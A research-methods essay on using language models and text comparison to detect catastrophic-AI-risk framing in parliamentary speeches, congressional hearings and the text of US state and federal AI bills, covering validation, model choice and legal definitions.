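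The category includes passages that describe deaths in the millions, humanity as the victim, AI that permanently escapes human control, or AI that helps someone make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also includes passages in which the speaker's own label is "catastrophic" or "existential", unless the passage points to a smaller harm, and passages in which a fictional out-of-control machine stands for real AI.

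The frame excludes threats to a firm, an industry or one country's institutions. It also excludes harm to individuals, rivalry between states by itself, and disasters not caused by AI. Job losses are excluded unless the speaker goes on to discuss social collapse.

Use only the text. Ignore anything else you know about the speaker.

Return JSON with these fields, in this order:
  quotation:  the deciding words, copied exactly
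  reason:     one sentence naming the rule that applies
  invocation: yes / no / unclear
  source:     AI / other / not stated
  size:       the harm, in at most eight words
  route:      misuse / accident / loss of control / war / not stated /
              does not apply
  stance:     asserts / reports / asks / dismisses / does not apply
```

The quotation and the reason come first so that the model produces its evidence before its code. The question describes the harm without naming the frame, because some models rely on a category's name instead of its definition. Bills have no speaker, so they need different fields.

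Matthew Sag's remark about science fiction and Danielle Coffey's about the news industry are good tests because the wording of each is misleading. Under the codebook, the correct answers are:

| Field | Sag | Coffey |
|---|---|---|
| quotation | "a long way from the science fiction version" | "an existential threat to our industry" |
| reason | A fictional machine out of control stands for real AI | The harm is to one industry |
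| invocation | yes | no |
| source | AI | AI |
| size | Fictional machine out of control | One industry |
| route | loss of control | does not apply |
| stance | dismisses | does not apply |

A model that relies on the word "existential" would miscode Coffey, and one that skips the rule on fiction would miscode Sag. Sag's stance is the hardest field to code because "a long way from" could suggest that the machine will eventually exist, so a model might return "asserts".

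With seven fields, this is a complex task by Hilbig's standard. If a team finds many errors in the route and stance fields, it could first ask the model only about invocation, then ask the other questions about the positive passages in a second pass.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

The fullest use of this procedure on talk about AI is *Meeting the Coming Wave*, which Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg published in September 2026. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, leaving out procedural remarks and everything the chair said. Multilingual word lists for AI, automation and algorithms picked out 19,411 candidates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then coded each one in its original language and classified 5,317 (27%) as connecting AI with work.

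The model gave each of these speeches up to two diagnoses and up to two responses. A diagnosis presents AI as a threat to work or an opportunity for it. The four possible responses are regulating or restricting AI, enabling and investing in it, training people, and compensating those who lose out. The model also copied an excerpt as evidence.

One person coded 538 speeches as the main test. A second person coded 190 speeches that Chueri and Törnberg chose for their difficulty, including borderline cases and rare responses. The frame scores are micro-F1, which pools the right and wrong answers for all frames before calculating F1. They cover only speeches that both the person and the model coded as relevant.

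| Measure | Main test (538) | Hard test (190) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, accuracy | 97.8% | 85.8% |
| Relevance, kappa | 0.947 | 0.679 |
| Diagnosis, micro-F1 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Response, micro-F1 | 0.878 | 0.828 |

These are excellent scores for political text, but the recall doesn't seem to count relevant speeches that the word lists missed. In the main test, relevance had a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 95.7%. Together with the accuracy, those figures imply that about 30% of the 538 speeches were relevant. That is close to the share among the candidates and about 85 times the share among all speeches, so the test speeches almost certainly came from the candidates.

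The other gap is that micro-F1 can hide errors on rare frames. Compensation makes up 2.3% of the responses the model recorded, and the frame scores in the main test come from only about 155 speeches. A model that missed every call for compensation could still get a high micro-F1. A study of catastrophic risk should report precision and recall separately for the catastrophic risk frame.

Candidate speeches rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplied together, these figures imply that speeches about AI and work tripled from about 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches.

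Enabling and investing in AI made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Parties differed most in their diagnoses. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work, while 80–86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often. Members of governing parties were somewhat more positive than the opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for party family, country and year.

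The radical right's position on the opportunity side is the most surprising finding, because workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for such parties. It also seems unlikely to be the result of coding errors. Moving those parties to the radical left's position would take far more mistakes than the tests found, unless the model systematically misread the radical right.

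### From threats to work to catastrophe

The study codes threats to work, not catastrophes such as mass death or loss of human control. Chueri and Törnberg further analyzed the content of the threat speeches and found that 53.1% of it concerned lost jobs and income, 19.5% control in the workplace, and 14.8% falling behind in the AI economy. The last is a fear of too little AI, so the general label "threat" mixes opposite worries.

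The full set of 19,411 candidates would be a good starting point for a study of catastrophe, because a warning of extinction that never mentions jobs would be among the 14,094 that the model set aside. The team would need to add terms such as "autonomous weapons" and "superintelligence" to any word lists that lack them, and replace the question about work with the definition of catastrophic risk. It would also need fields for size, route and stance, since a speech that mocks fears of extinction fits neither "threat" nor "opportunity". Finally, it would need to drop the limit of two diagnoses, because the coding could otherwise omit a brief warning at the end of a long speech in favor of more prominent themes.

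The corpus would also need to grow, since it covers only floor debates in lower houses and unicameral legislatures. It therefore excludes Lord Hunt's question about superintelligent AI and Jeff Alstott's Senate testimony on engineered pandemics.

Testing would take the most resources, because a random sample would again contain very few positives. Precision would also fall. In the main test, the model wrongly accepted about 1.3% of the irrelevant speeches. If 1% of the 19,411 candidates raised catastrophe, the same error rates would produce about 186 correct hits and 250 false ones, for a precision of 43%.

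### Asking the model to propose the frames

A researcher can also have the model suggest the categories. Maël Kubli did this with Llama 3, an open model, in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025). The data were 19,538 sentences from 133 European Parliament debates between 2000 and 2023 that mentioned AI. The procedure has several stages:

1. For each sentence, the model writes a few thoughts on whether it contains a frame about AI, using Entman's definition, and then answers yes or no.
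2. It summarizes each frame in at most ten words.
3. It receives the summaries in batches of 50 and proposes up to nine categories for each batch. A fifth of each batch carries over to the next.
4. The researcher merges and discards categories. Kubli reduced 83 to 11, including one for "no frame".
5. The model rates how well each category fits each sentence on a scale from 1 to 7, giving a reason. It then sees the best-fitting categories again and picks one or two.

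Two research assistants coded 1,250 sentences, and Kubli kept the 996 on which they agreed. On these, the model correctly judged whether a frame was present 84% of the time, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.78. It chose the right category 79% of the time, compared with 83% agreement between the assistants. Dropping the 254 disputed sentences removed many of the hardest cases, so the model would probably do worse on a new sample.

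The paper reports a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.73 for categories, but that precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.52. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from averaging. If the F1 gives common categories more weight and the precision treats all categories equally, then the model did well on the common categories and badly on some rare ones, which would make it less useful for studying rare frames.

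The third stage is also unlikely to produce a category for catastrophe. If 1% of the summaries were about it, at most about half of the batches of 50 would contain one, and it would be one of 50 summaries from which nine categories are drawn. Researchers who already know which frame they want should write the category themselves. The method is more useful for finding neighbouring frames that are missing from a codebook.

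### Whether the model applies the codebook

A model can give the right code without using the definition in the prompt, because it already associates words like "protest" or "existential risk" with certain texts. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) presents seven tests to detect this. One adds a rule that a category doesn't apply if the text discusses an elephant, and a remark about elephants to the text. The code should change only when both additions are present. Another swaps the names of the categories, so that the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination".

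The two small open models that went through all seven tests did poorly on both of these. Their F1 scores on three real codebooks ranged from 0.14 to 0.65. After Halterman and Keith had removed the clarifications and examples from one codebook, also removing the definitions raised the score. One model coded a sentence about school funding as welfare, although the codebook said that welfare "excludes education", and the same kind of error would put Coffey's testimony under catastrophic risk.

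Further training on hand-coded examples raised one model's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82 on reports of political violence in Pakistan. But Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that such gains don't mean a model follows the definitions more closely. They swapped definitions among categories in the same three datasets. On protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original categories 56% of the time. Training made two models keep to the original categories more often on all three datasets. It made them follow the new definitions reliably more often in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by two percentage points.

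Newer models seem to be better at applying the definitions they are given. Mamaev and colleagues had Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 code the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, such as protest and terrorism. They also reworded some definitions without changing the rules. For protest, switching definitions changed 40–47% of the codes, depending on the model, while rewording changed 6–12%. Switching had the larger effect for every concept and every model. When a report described nurses picketing a hospital, all three models counted it as a protest under a 2021 definition but not under the 2024 edition, citing the new rule that excludes strikes.

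These findings don't really conflict. Mishra and colleagues tested older, smaller models and paired names with definitions that contradicted them, which a sensible codebook would not do. Mamaev and colleagues used definitions that real projects had published, but they measured only whether the codes changed, not whether they were correct. Some of the codes must have been wrong. One definition of assassination was identical to another except that it also required the victim to die, so any text that met it should also have met the looser one. Between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts that met the stricter definition did not get the looser code.

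The same comparison would work for catastrophic risk. A team could run the prompt with the narrow definition and then with Chin's broader one, which includes severe disruption of the global order. The code for John Moolenaar's remark about "freedom or digital tyranny" should change from no to yes, and the code for Alstott's warning should stay yes. If rewording the prompt while keeping the same definition changes as many codes as switching definitions does, the model is probably applying a meaning of catastrophe other than the one in the prompt.

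A model can't repair vague instructions, even if it follows them perfectly. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, point out that human coders ask questions when a rule is unclear, such as whether strikes count as protests. A model usually returns a plausible code instead, and the researcher may never notice that the rule was unclear. A more accurate model would apply the incomplete rule more consistently and leave the bias in place. This is a good reason to have two people code about 50 passages for AI risk frames before anyone writes a prompt.

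### Different models, different findings

Even with a good codebook, the choice of model can determine the result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeated the coding in a 2019 study, which had found that Russian state-controlled news credits domestic politicians with good economic news and blames foreign governments or global markets for bad news. Different language models led to opposing conclusions about the same news because the models coded implied credit and blame in systematically different ways. Stance toward AI risk is often implied too, as in Senator Romney's question about bad actors who might "threaten humanity".

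The best model varies by task, so a team can't rely on general reputation to choose one. In Hilbig's test, eight of the nine models came first on at least one task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average F1, at 0.668, but the top four models were within 0.021 of each other. Hilbig recommends testing several models on 100 to 300 hand-coded cases from the project itself. For a rare frame, the team would have to add cases likely to contain it to that sample.

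A useful safeguard is to code every text with two or three models and a few prompt wordings, then report the range of results. If the share of speeches about AI that mention catastrophe doubles over time under every combination, the trend probably isn't an artifact of one model. Different models can still make the same mistake, so agreement between them can't replace human checks.

### Models that change or disappear

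A company can change or withdraw a commercial model, and then nobody can repeat the coding exactly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that such changes may happen without notice and advises researchers to record the model version and the prompt. These records help others understand a study but don't preserve the model. The version that Chueri and Törnberg used had "preview" in its name, which suggests that Google didn't intend it to be permanent.

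Downloadable models avoid this problem because a team can keep the exact file. The loss in accuracy can be small. Hilbig compared the best downloadable model with the best commercial one on each task. The commercial model's F1 was higher by 0.015 on average, and by about 0.05 on the most complex tasks. All five downloadable models ran on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

Gemma and Qwen gave more stable answers than Claude Sonnet 5 in tests by Mamaev and colleagues. They ran Gemma and Qwen at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. On four of the six concepts, a second run on different equipment reproduced about 99% of the codes. Claude Sonnet 5, which they ran without control over temperature, reproduced 92% of 182 codes. If 8% of codes change between identical runs, those changes could easily hide a small trend in a rare frame.

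### Famous speakers and neutral passages

Language models are trained on a lot of text about politicians and AI executives. If a prompt names Mark Beall, the model may code a vague remark as a warning because it associates him with warnings. Chueri and Törnberg withheld their hypotheses and each speaker's party family and government status from the model. This is a sensible precaution, but a speech can still reveal who gave it, and a well-known speech may have been in the model's training data.

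A researcher could easily test whether a speaker's name affects the model's coding by having it code the same 100 passages twice, once with Beall's name attached and once with the name of Nvidia's William Dally, and counting how many codes change. Any change would be an error, since the words are the same. Removing names from the text reduces the problem, but can make it harder to tell whose warning a speaker is reporting.

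Models may also find frames in neutral text, especially when the prompt asks them to look for one, but the evidence is mixed. Judging by the scores, about 270 of Kubli's 996 parliamentary sentences had no frame, and the model wrongly flagged almost none of them. In paragraphs from newspaper articles about encryption, the precision for finding a frame was only 0.75. The German study of nuclear energy had the same problem with news articles.

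Parliamentary speech may be easier to code than news because speakers usually argue for something. But hearings also contain long technical answers, which may be closer to news, so the sample for human checking should include many routine passages about AI, such as testimony on procurement or weather forecasting. An "unclear" option helps if the team reports how often the model uses it and how it counts those passages in the totals.

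### Choosing the result

Each combination of model, prompt and settings creates a slightly different dataset, so a researcher can keep trying combinations until one supports the desired conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its title for any wrong conclusion that results from such choices, whether or not the researcher intended it. The study repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

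They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels at the usual 5% significance level.

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
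| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall error rate | 31% | 50% |

The overall rate of wrong conclusions averages the error rates on hypotheses with a difference and those without one. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the 18 models, and the small Llama model's rate was barely below the 53% that random labels gave. High accuracy didn't prevent wrong conclusions, which occurred 16% of the time on one task despite a weighted F1 of 96%. For some models, the rate of wrong conclusions exceeded 65% on the harder tasks, which included sorting tweets by frame.

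Researchers could easily manipulate results on purpose through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 98% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68% at least one reversed it. With only the seven best models, it was still possible to produce a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference and to hide 68% of the real differences.

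These rates probably overstate the danger for a study that starts now, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and error rates fell as models improved. The test is also strict. It treats results just above and just below the 5% threshold as opposite conclusions, even if the estimates are nearly the same. Two careful human coders would sometimes disagree in that way too. But Baumann and colleagues found many errors far from the threshold, and researchers will still be free to choose among models as the models improve.

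The best protection is to choose the models, prompts and tests in advance and then report results from every combination. In the test, conclusions drawn from just 100 human labels had a false-positive rate of about 10%, well below the rate for the models' labels, but they missed many real differences. Statistical correction of machine labels involves a similar trade-off between false positives and missed differences.

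The collection of AI hearings in Congress is small enough for people to check every paragraph that the models flag. Suppose that three models, each run with two prompts, together flag 1,500 of the 40,000 paragraphs. People could read all 1,500 in about 13 hours, at 30 seconds each, and make the final decision on every one. The choice of model would then affect only the warnings that all six combinations missed, and a random sample of the unflagged paragraphs would give a rough estimate of how many there are.

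## Detecting risk in the text of bills

A bill can regulate catastrophic risk from AI without using any of the words that speakers use for it. One example is the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature first passed, which is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University, as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. The text contains none of the five seed terms tested earlier, which include "catastrophic".

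New York then rewrote the law. The governor had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it entirely with California's, and the governor and legislature agreed on a text much closer to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The new version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains the word "catastrophic" at least 20 times, but it drops the ban on deployment and lowers the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A chart of the word's frequency would therefore suggest a sharp rise in concern just as the law became weaker in these two respects.

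### Findings, definitions, thresholds and duties

Risk can appear in several parts of a bill, each with a different function. Findings, the part most like a speech, explain why the legislature is acting and usually don't oblige anyone to do anything. The findings in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, mention catastrophic risks including "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Another finding cites testimony from legislative hearings, so a warning from a hearing can reappear in a law.

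Definitions fix what a term covers in the rest of the bill. Thresholds determine who must comply. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Duties are required actions, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

Defined terms make word counts hard to interpret because they recur whenever a duty refers to them. SB 53's list of ten topics that a large developer's plan must cover contains "catastrophic risk" or its plural five times. Other duties depend on the definition without repeating the phrase. For example, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, but also unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that injures even one person. A coder has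 to follow the chain of definitions to know what the reporting duty covers.

The opening of a bill can also omit risks that appear later in the text. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of very large AI systems to join a federal testing programme before deploying them. Its opening mentions risks to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets, but not catastrophe. Much later, the bill tasks the programme with helping Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity".

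*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes an earlier study that ran a topic model on summaries of 204 congressional AI bills, each 10 to 50 words long. Summaries that short may be enough to identify a bill's subject, but they probably leave out details such as definitions and numerical thresholds.

The formatting of bill files also causes problems. The threshold of 10^26 operations appears as "1026" in the text of Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A program that read this as 1,026 would treat the law as covering practically every AI model ever trained. In the PDF of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House on federal oversight of advanced AI, line breaks and line numbers split the word "catastrophic", even where the bill defines the term. New York prints new law in capitals, so a case-sensitive search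 for "catastrophic" would find the word in the findings but miss it in the law itself.

### Fifty people or several million

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

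1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's final text and Illinois's SB 315 differ from this definition only in details such as how the numbers are written. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act keeps the amounts but adds cyber weapons to the first item.

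| Text | Term | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first version | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, final RAISE Act, SB 315, FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| S. 2938 | Loss-of-control scenario | No minimum | No minimum |
| Chin's survey of AI risks | Catastrophic risk | For example, several million deaths | No amount; severe disruption of the global order also counts |

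Three million deaths would be nearly 60,000 times the 51-person threshold in California's definition. The law would also cover 51 serious injuries with no deaths, or an AI agent that stole slightly over $1 billion without hurting anyone.

A statutory threshold is a minimum that an attack killing millions would also exceed, so this gap doesn't show that legislators regard 51 injuries as comparable to a pandemic. But any count that combines uses of "catastrophic" in bills and in scholars' testimony needs to note the difference in the scale of harm.

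In other ways, the statutory definition is narrower than Chin's, so raising its threshold from 50 people to several million would not make the two match. The statute requires a single incident, which seems to exclude the gradual loss of control on Chin's list. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it probably excludes a war that the US military's own AI helped to escalate.

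S. 2938 defines a loss-of-control scenario much more broadly. Its definition includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which could describe a bank's chatbot that writes a poem. This doesn't meet the codebook for speech, which requires a lasting loss of human control. The bill still qualifies because of the task on existential threats. Its definition of artificial superintelligence also refers to "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

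### Coding each part separately

Coders can use the same categories for a risk's source, size and route in bills as in speech. A bill has no speaker, so instead of a stance, coders record how each clause deals with the risk.

| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Part | Findings or purposes, definition, threshold, or operative clause |
| Function | Expresses concern, sets the scope, requires or forbids something, or makes an exception |
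| Harm | The minimum in the text, and whether the clause covers harms that the codebook counts as catastrophic |
| Route | Misuse, accident, loss of control, war, or not stated |
| Linked terms | Defined terms on which the clause depends |
| Who must act | Developers, an agency, a task force, or nobody |

The coder then classifies the whole bill. Catastrophic risk is operative if at least one duty depends on it, directly or through a definition. It is preamble-only if it appears only in the findings, as in a hypothetical bill that mentions the risk of human extinction and then funds university scholarships. A keyword search would flag that bill but miss the first version of the RAISE Act.

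| Text | Findings or purposes | Definitions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people | Developers publish plans and report incidents |
| RAISE Act, first version | None | 100 or more people | Developers may not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, final version | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people | Developers publish plans and report incidents |
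| SB 315 | None | Over 50 people | The same, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| S. 2938 | Other risks only | Superintelligence as a risk to humanity | Developers join a testing programme that assesses existential threats |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Over 50 people | Developers publish plans and hire outside auditors |

Catastrophic risk is operative in all six texts, but a study that coded only findings and purposes would detect it in two.

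A strict coder could exclude four of these definitions because of the 50-person minimum, since the codebook excludes passages that apply the label "catastrophic" to a smaller harm. It seems better to include them, because the first item in each covers the same weapons that the codebook accepts when speakers mention them. Recording the minimum in a column of the dataset would make it easy for other researchers to exclude these definitions.

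### One proposal, several documents

A single proposal can produce several bills. The RAISE Act had companion bills, S. 6953 in New York's Senate and A. 6453 in its Assembly. A third bill, A. 9449, amended and rewrote the act, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Counting bill numbers would therefore give three New York measures on catastrophic AI harm, although the state has only one law.

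AGORA's entry for A. 6453 lists the enactment date as 19 December 2025 and reproduces the first version. A researcher who treated that text as New York's current law would record the wrong term, the wrong threshold and a ban that no longer exists.

Amendments can also change a code while a bill is still under debate. An early California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later one gives it as more than 50. A dataset should therefore record which version of each bill it uses. A study of what legislators first proposed would use the introduced version, and a study of the law would use the final one.

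Omnibus acts combine many subjects in one text. A June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a first title on governing frontier AI. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office says was developed as part of the same framework. *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, lists it as H.R. 9925. A collection that includes drafts from members' websites could count this proposal twice. If an omnibus act is coded as one document, a brief title on catastrophic risk also makes the whole act positive, whatever the rest covers.

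Reintroduced bills inflate counts that span more than one Congress. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors can introduce them again under new numbers. A reintroduced bill is evidence of continued interest from its sponsors, but not of interest from anyone new.

Copying between bills has a similar effect. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats several of SB 53's findings almost word for word, with "General Assembly" in place of "Legislature". The proposals discussed here total nine documents, including that bill, the two New York companions, the later amendment and the discussion draft. Eight are introduced bills, which produced three laws. For a chart of trends, the best unit is probably one proposal per legislature per session. The researcher then has to decide when two texts are the same proposal, which requires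 a measure of how much language they share.

### Measuring shared language

The usual method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of words and compares the two sets. The sentence "developers must report incidents" contains two three-word sequences, "developers must report" and "must report incidents". Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct sequences that both texts contain, divided by the number that appear in either:

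J = shared sequences / all distinct sequences

A value of 1 means that the sets are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

The third item in SB 53's definition is "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The FRONTIER Act has "evading control of such developer or a user of such model". The similarity of these clauses depends heavily on the length of the sequences:

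| Length of sequence | Shared | In either clause | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Two words | 2 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Three words | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Longer word sequences produce fewer accidental matches, but here they fail to match two clauses that mean nearly the same thing. Single words produce many accidental matches, since almost any two bills share "of" and "or".

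Alignment handles small edits better. The program lines up two passages in order, allowing for substituted and skipped words. Suppose each match adds 2 points and each substituted or skipped word subtracts 1. In these clauses, "evading", "control", "of", "developer", "or" and "user" match in the same order, which adds 12 points. One substitution ("such" for "its") and three skipped words subtract 4, so the score is 8. Two identical copies of the California clause would score 18.

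Alignment is slower than searching for shared sequences, and a collection of 1,804 bills has about 1.6 million pairs, so it makes sense to use shared sequences to find likely pairs and align only those. Researchers should also first remove standard legal phrases, such as "nothing in this article shall be construed", because unrelated bills share them.

Jaccard similarity can understate copying when two texts differ in length. New York's final RAISE Act has a 25-word finding about catastrophic risk that is identical to the start of a 42-word finding in California's SB 53. All 23 of its three-word sequences are among California's 40, so the Jaccard similarity is 23/40, or about 0.58. A second measure, containment, divides the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter text, which gives 100% here. The 17 words that New York left out mention malicious use, malfunctions, hacking,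 biological attacks and loss of control, so the route to catastrophic risk in its finding is "not stated" despite the 100% containment.

A small cut can also change what the law requires. In SB 53, unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The FRONTIER Act copies the clause without that condition, so a theft of weights would count even if it hurt nobody. Containment is again 100% despite this change. Text comparison is good at tracing where language came from, but someone still has to read the differences to see how they affect the law.

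### What Brown University and the ACLU found

The largest study of copied language in AI bills, from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, covers 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025, selected by keyword. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) summarize their analysis in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*.

Pham and colleagues compared the bills with model bills, templates that advocacy groups or companies write for legislators to adapt. One template, the Lawyers' Committee Model Bill, was the acknowledged basis of the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. They found that this template also shares substantial language with 11 other bills, in Congress and in states including Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Washington. Journalists had linked six state bills to a template that the human-resources company Workday reportedly developed,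 and the researchers found a seventh in Oklahoma.

Shared language alone doesn't show who copied from whom, since two bills can draw on the same template. Dates and records of who drafted a bill help. The sample also ends before California enacted SB 53 and before New York and Illinois adopted its definition. Running the same comparison on bills from 2025 and 2026 should easily identify the bills that share that definition.

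The study used a topic model to identify almost 500 state bills on generative AI, many about election deepfakes or explicit synthetic images. Over 400 state bills and more than 100 in Congress, together about 30% of the sample, would set up task forces. That share is a good reason to record who must act under each bill. A bill that would have a committee study catastrophic risk and a bill that would forbid a dangerous deployment both have operative clauses, but only the second would restrict developers.

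Pham and colleagues also graphed the definitions within single bills, linking each term to the terms it depends on. In the American Privacy Rights Act, which defines 60 terms, "sensitive covered data" relied heavily on other terms. The graphs can also show circular definitions, as in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, where "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" each depend on the other. For AI risk, such graphs could be used to find every duty that depends on "catastrophic risk", including those that never repeat the phrase.

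A program that follows cross-references in bills would need some human help. The FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to some of them by letter, such as "subsection (l)" for the twelfth. The letters are probably left over from an earlier draft, and a program that followed them literally would not find the definitions.

### The Denver tracker and AGORA

The University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) tracks AI bills in all US states and territories. CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* describes the tracker's keyword patterns and two-tier rule. "Core AI" bills are mainly about AI, while "Adjacent AI" bills mention it as a tool within another subject, such as health care or criminal justice. Unlike the AI Index's series on laws, the tracker includes bills that failed.

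The two tiers separate laws about AI from laws that merely use it, but they don't show how serious a danger each law addresses. A state bill on laboratory security that mentioned AI-designed pathogens could fall in the adjacent tier, where a study limited to core bills would miss it. The tracker's themes are also mostly names of technologies, such as "machine learning" and "deepfake/synthetic media", so they don't identify the harm a bill is meant to prevent.

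CAID counts 2,736 core bills since 2019, including 64 in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. Those three years total 1,049, and the other 1,687 bills are hard to place because CAID describes 2023 as the first major surge and 2025 as nearly double the previous peak. Unless 2026 brought a very large number of bills, the total and the yearly figures may follow different counting rules. This is worth checking in the underlying data before plotting the trend.

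The tracker's main test doesn't measure recall. CAID compared its bills with a list from the National Conference of State Legislatures and reports that, of 3,502 laws on that list in its dataset, the tracker captures "all bills that appear in both sources". This would be true of any tracker, since a bill it missed wouldn't appear in both. If the full list had 5,000 entries and the tracker found 3,502, the statement would still be true, but recall would be 70%. Pham and colleagues also point out that English keywords can miss bills in Puerto Rico, where some are in Spanish.

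AGORA covers more kinds of document, including federal agency policies and documents from foreign governments and companies. Its editors tag each text for risks, applications and governance strategies, and a second editor is supposed to review the tags. The tags for SB 53 and the first RAISE Act had not yet been reviewed. Researchers who test a program against AGORA's tags should therefore check whether each document's tags have been reviewed.

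A language model could also sort AGORA's documents by the AI Risk Repository's categories, but this would put ordinary hacking and mass-casualty weapons in the same category, as it did for the state committees' reports. Coding each clause for the size of the harm would separate the two.

### Scoring bills against a rubric

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, from July 2026, scores AI policies on five subjects: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Its rubric divides these into 31 items, such as incident reporting and export controls. Carvão and three colleagues developed it with 24 expert interviews and 91 model policies. The scoring has three main steps:

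1. A program splits each policy into passages of 200 words, each overlapping the next by 50 words. The 91 policies produced 1,854 passages.
2. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every passage and every rubric item.
3. For each item, the policy receives the score of its most similar passage.

Using the highest passage score as the policy's score is useful for long bills. If three passages score 30, 35 and 62 for incident reporting, the policy scores 62, whereas an average of 42 would partly obscure the relevant passage. But one stray passage can raise the score of an entire act. The score also measures only whether a topic is present, so a clause that exempts developers from reporting could score as high as one that requires it.

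In the main validation, 73 of the 91 policies (80%) scored highest on the subject the team had assigned them. The test was lenient because the team had also used these policies to develop the rubric. Most of the mismatches were among the 20 safety policies, which scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). The overlap is partly deliberate, since both rubrics include cybersecurity, but it makes the instrument least reliable in the area closest to catastrophic risk.

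The team then applied the instrument to 883 American documents from AGORA. Its totals roughly matched those of GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but the models diverged on safety and national security. The team spot-checked its classifications against AGORA's tags but reported no agreement score, though it could have calculated one because 29 of AGORA's 78 tags correspond to the instrument's subjects.

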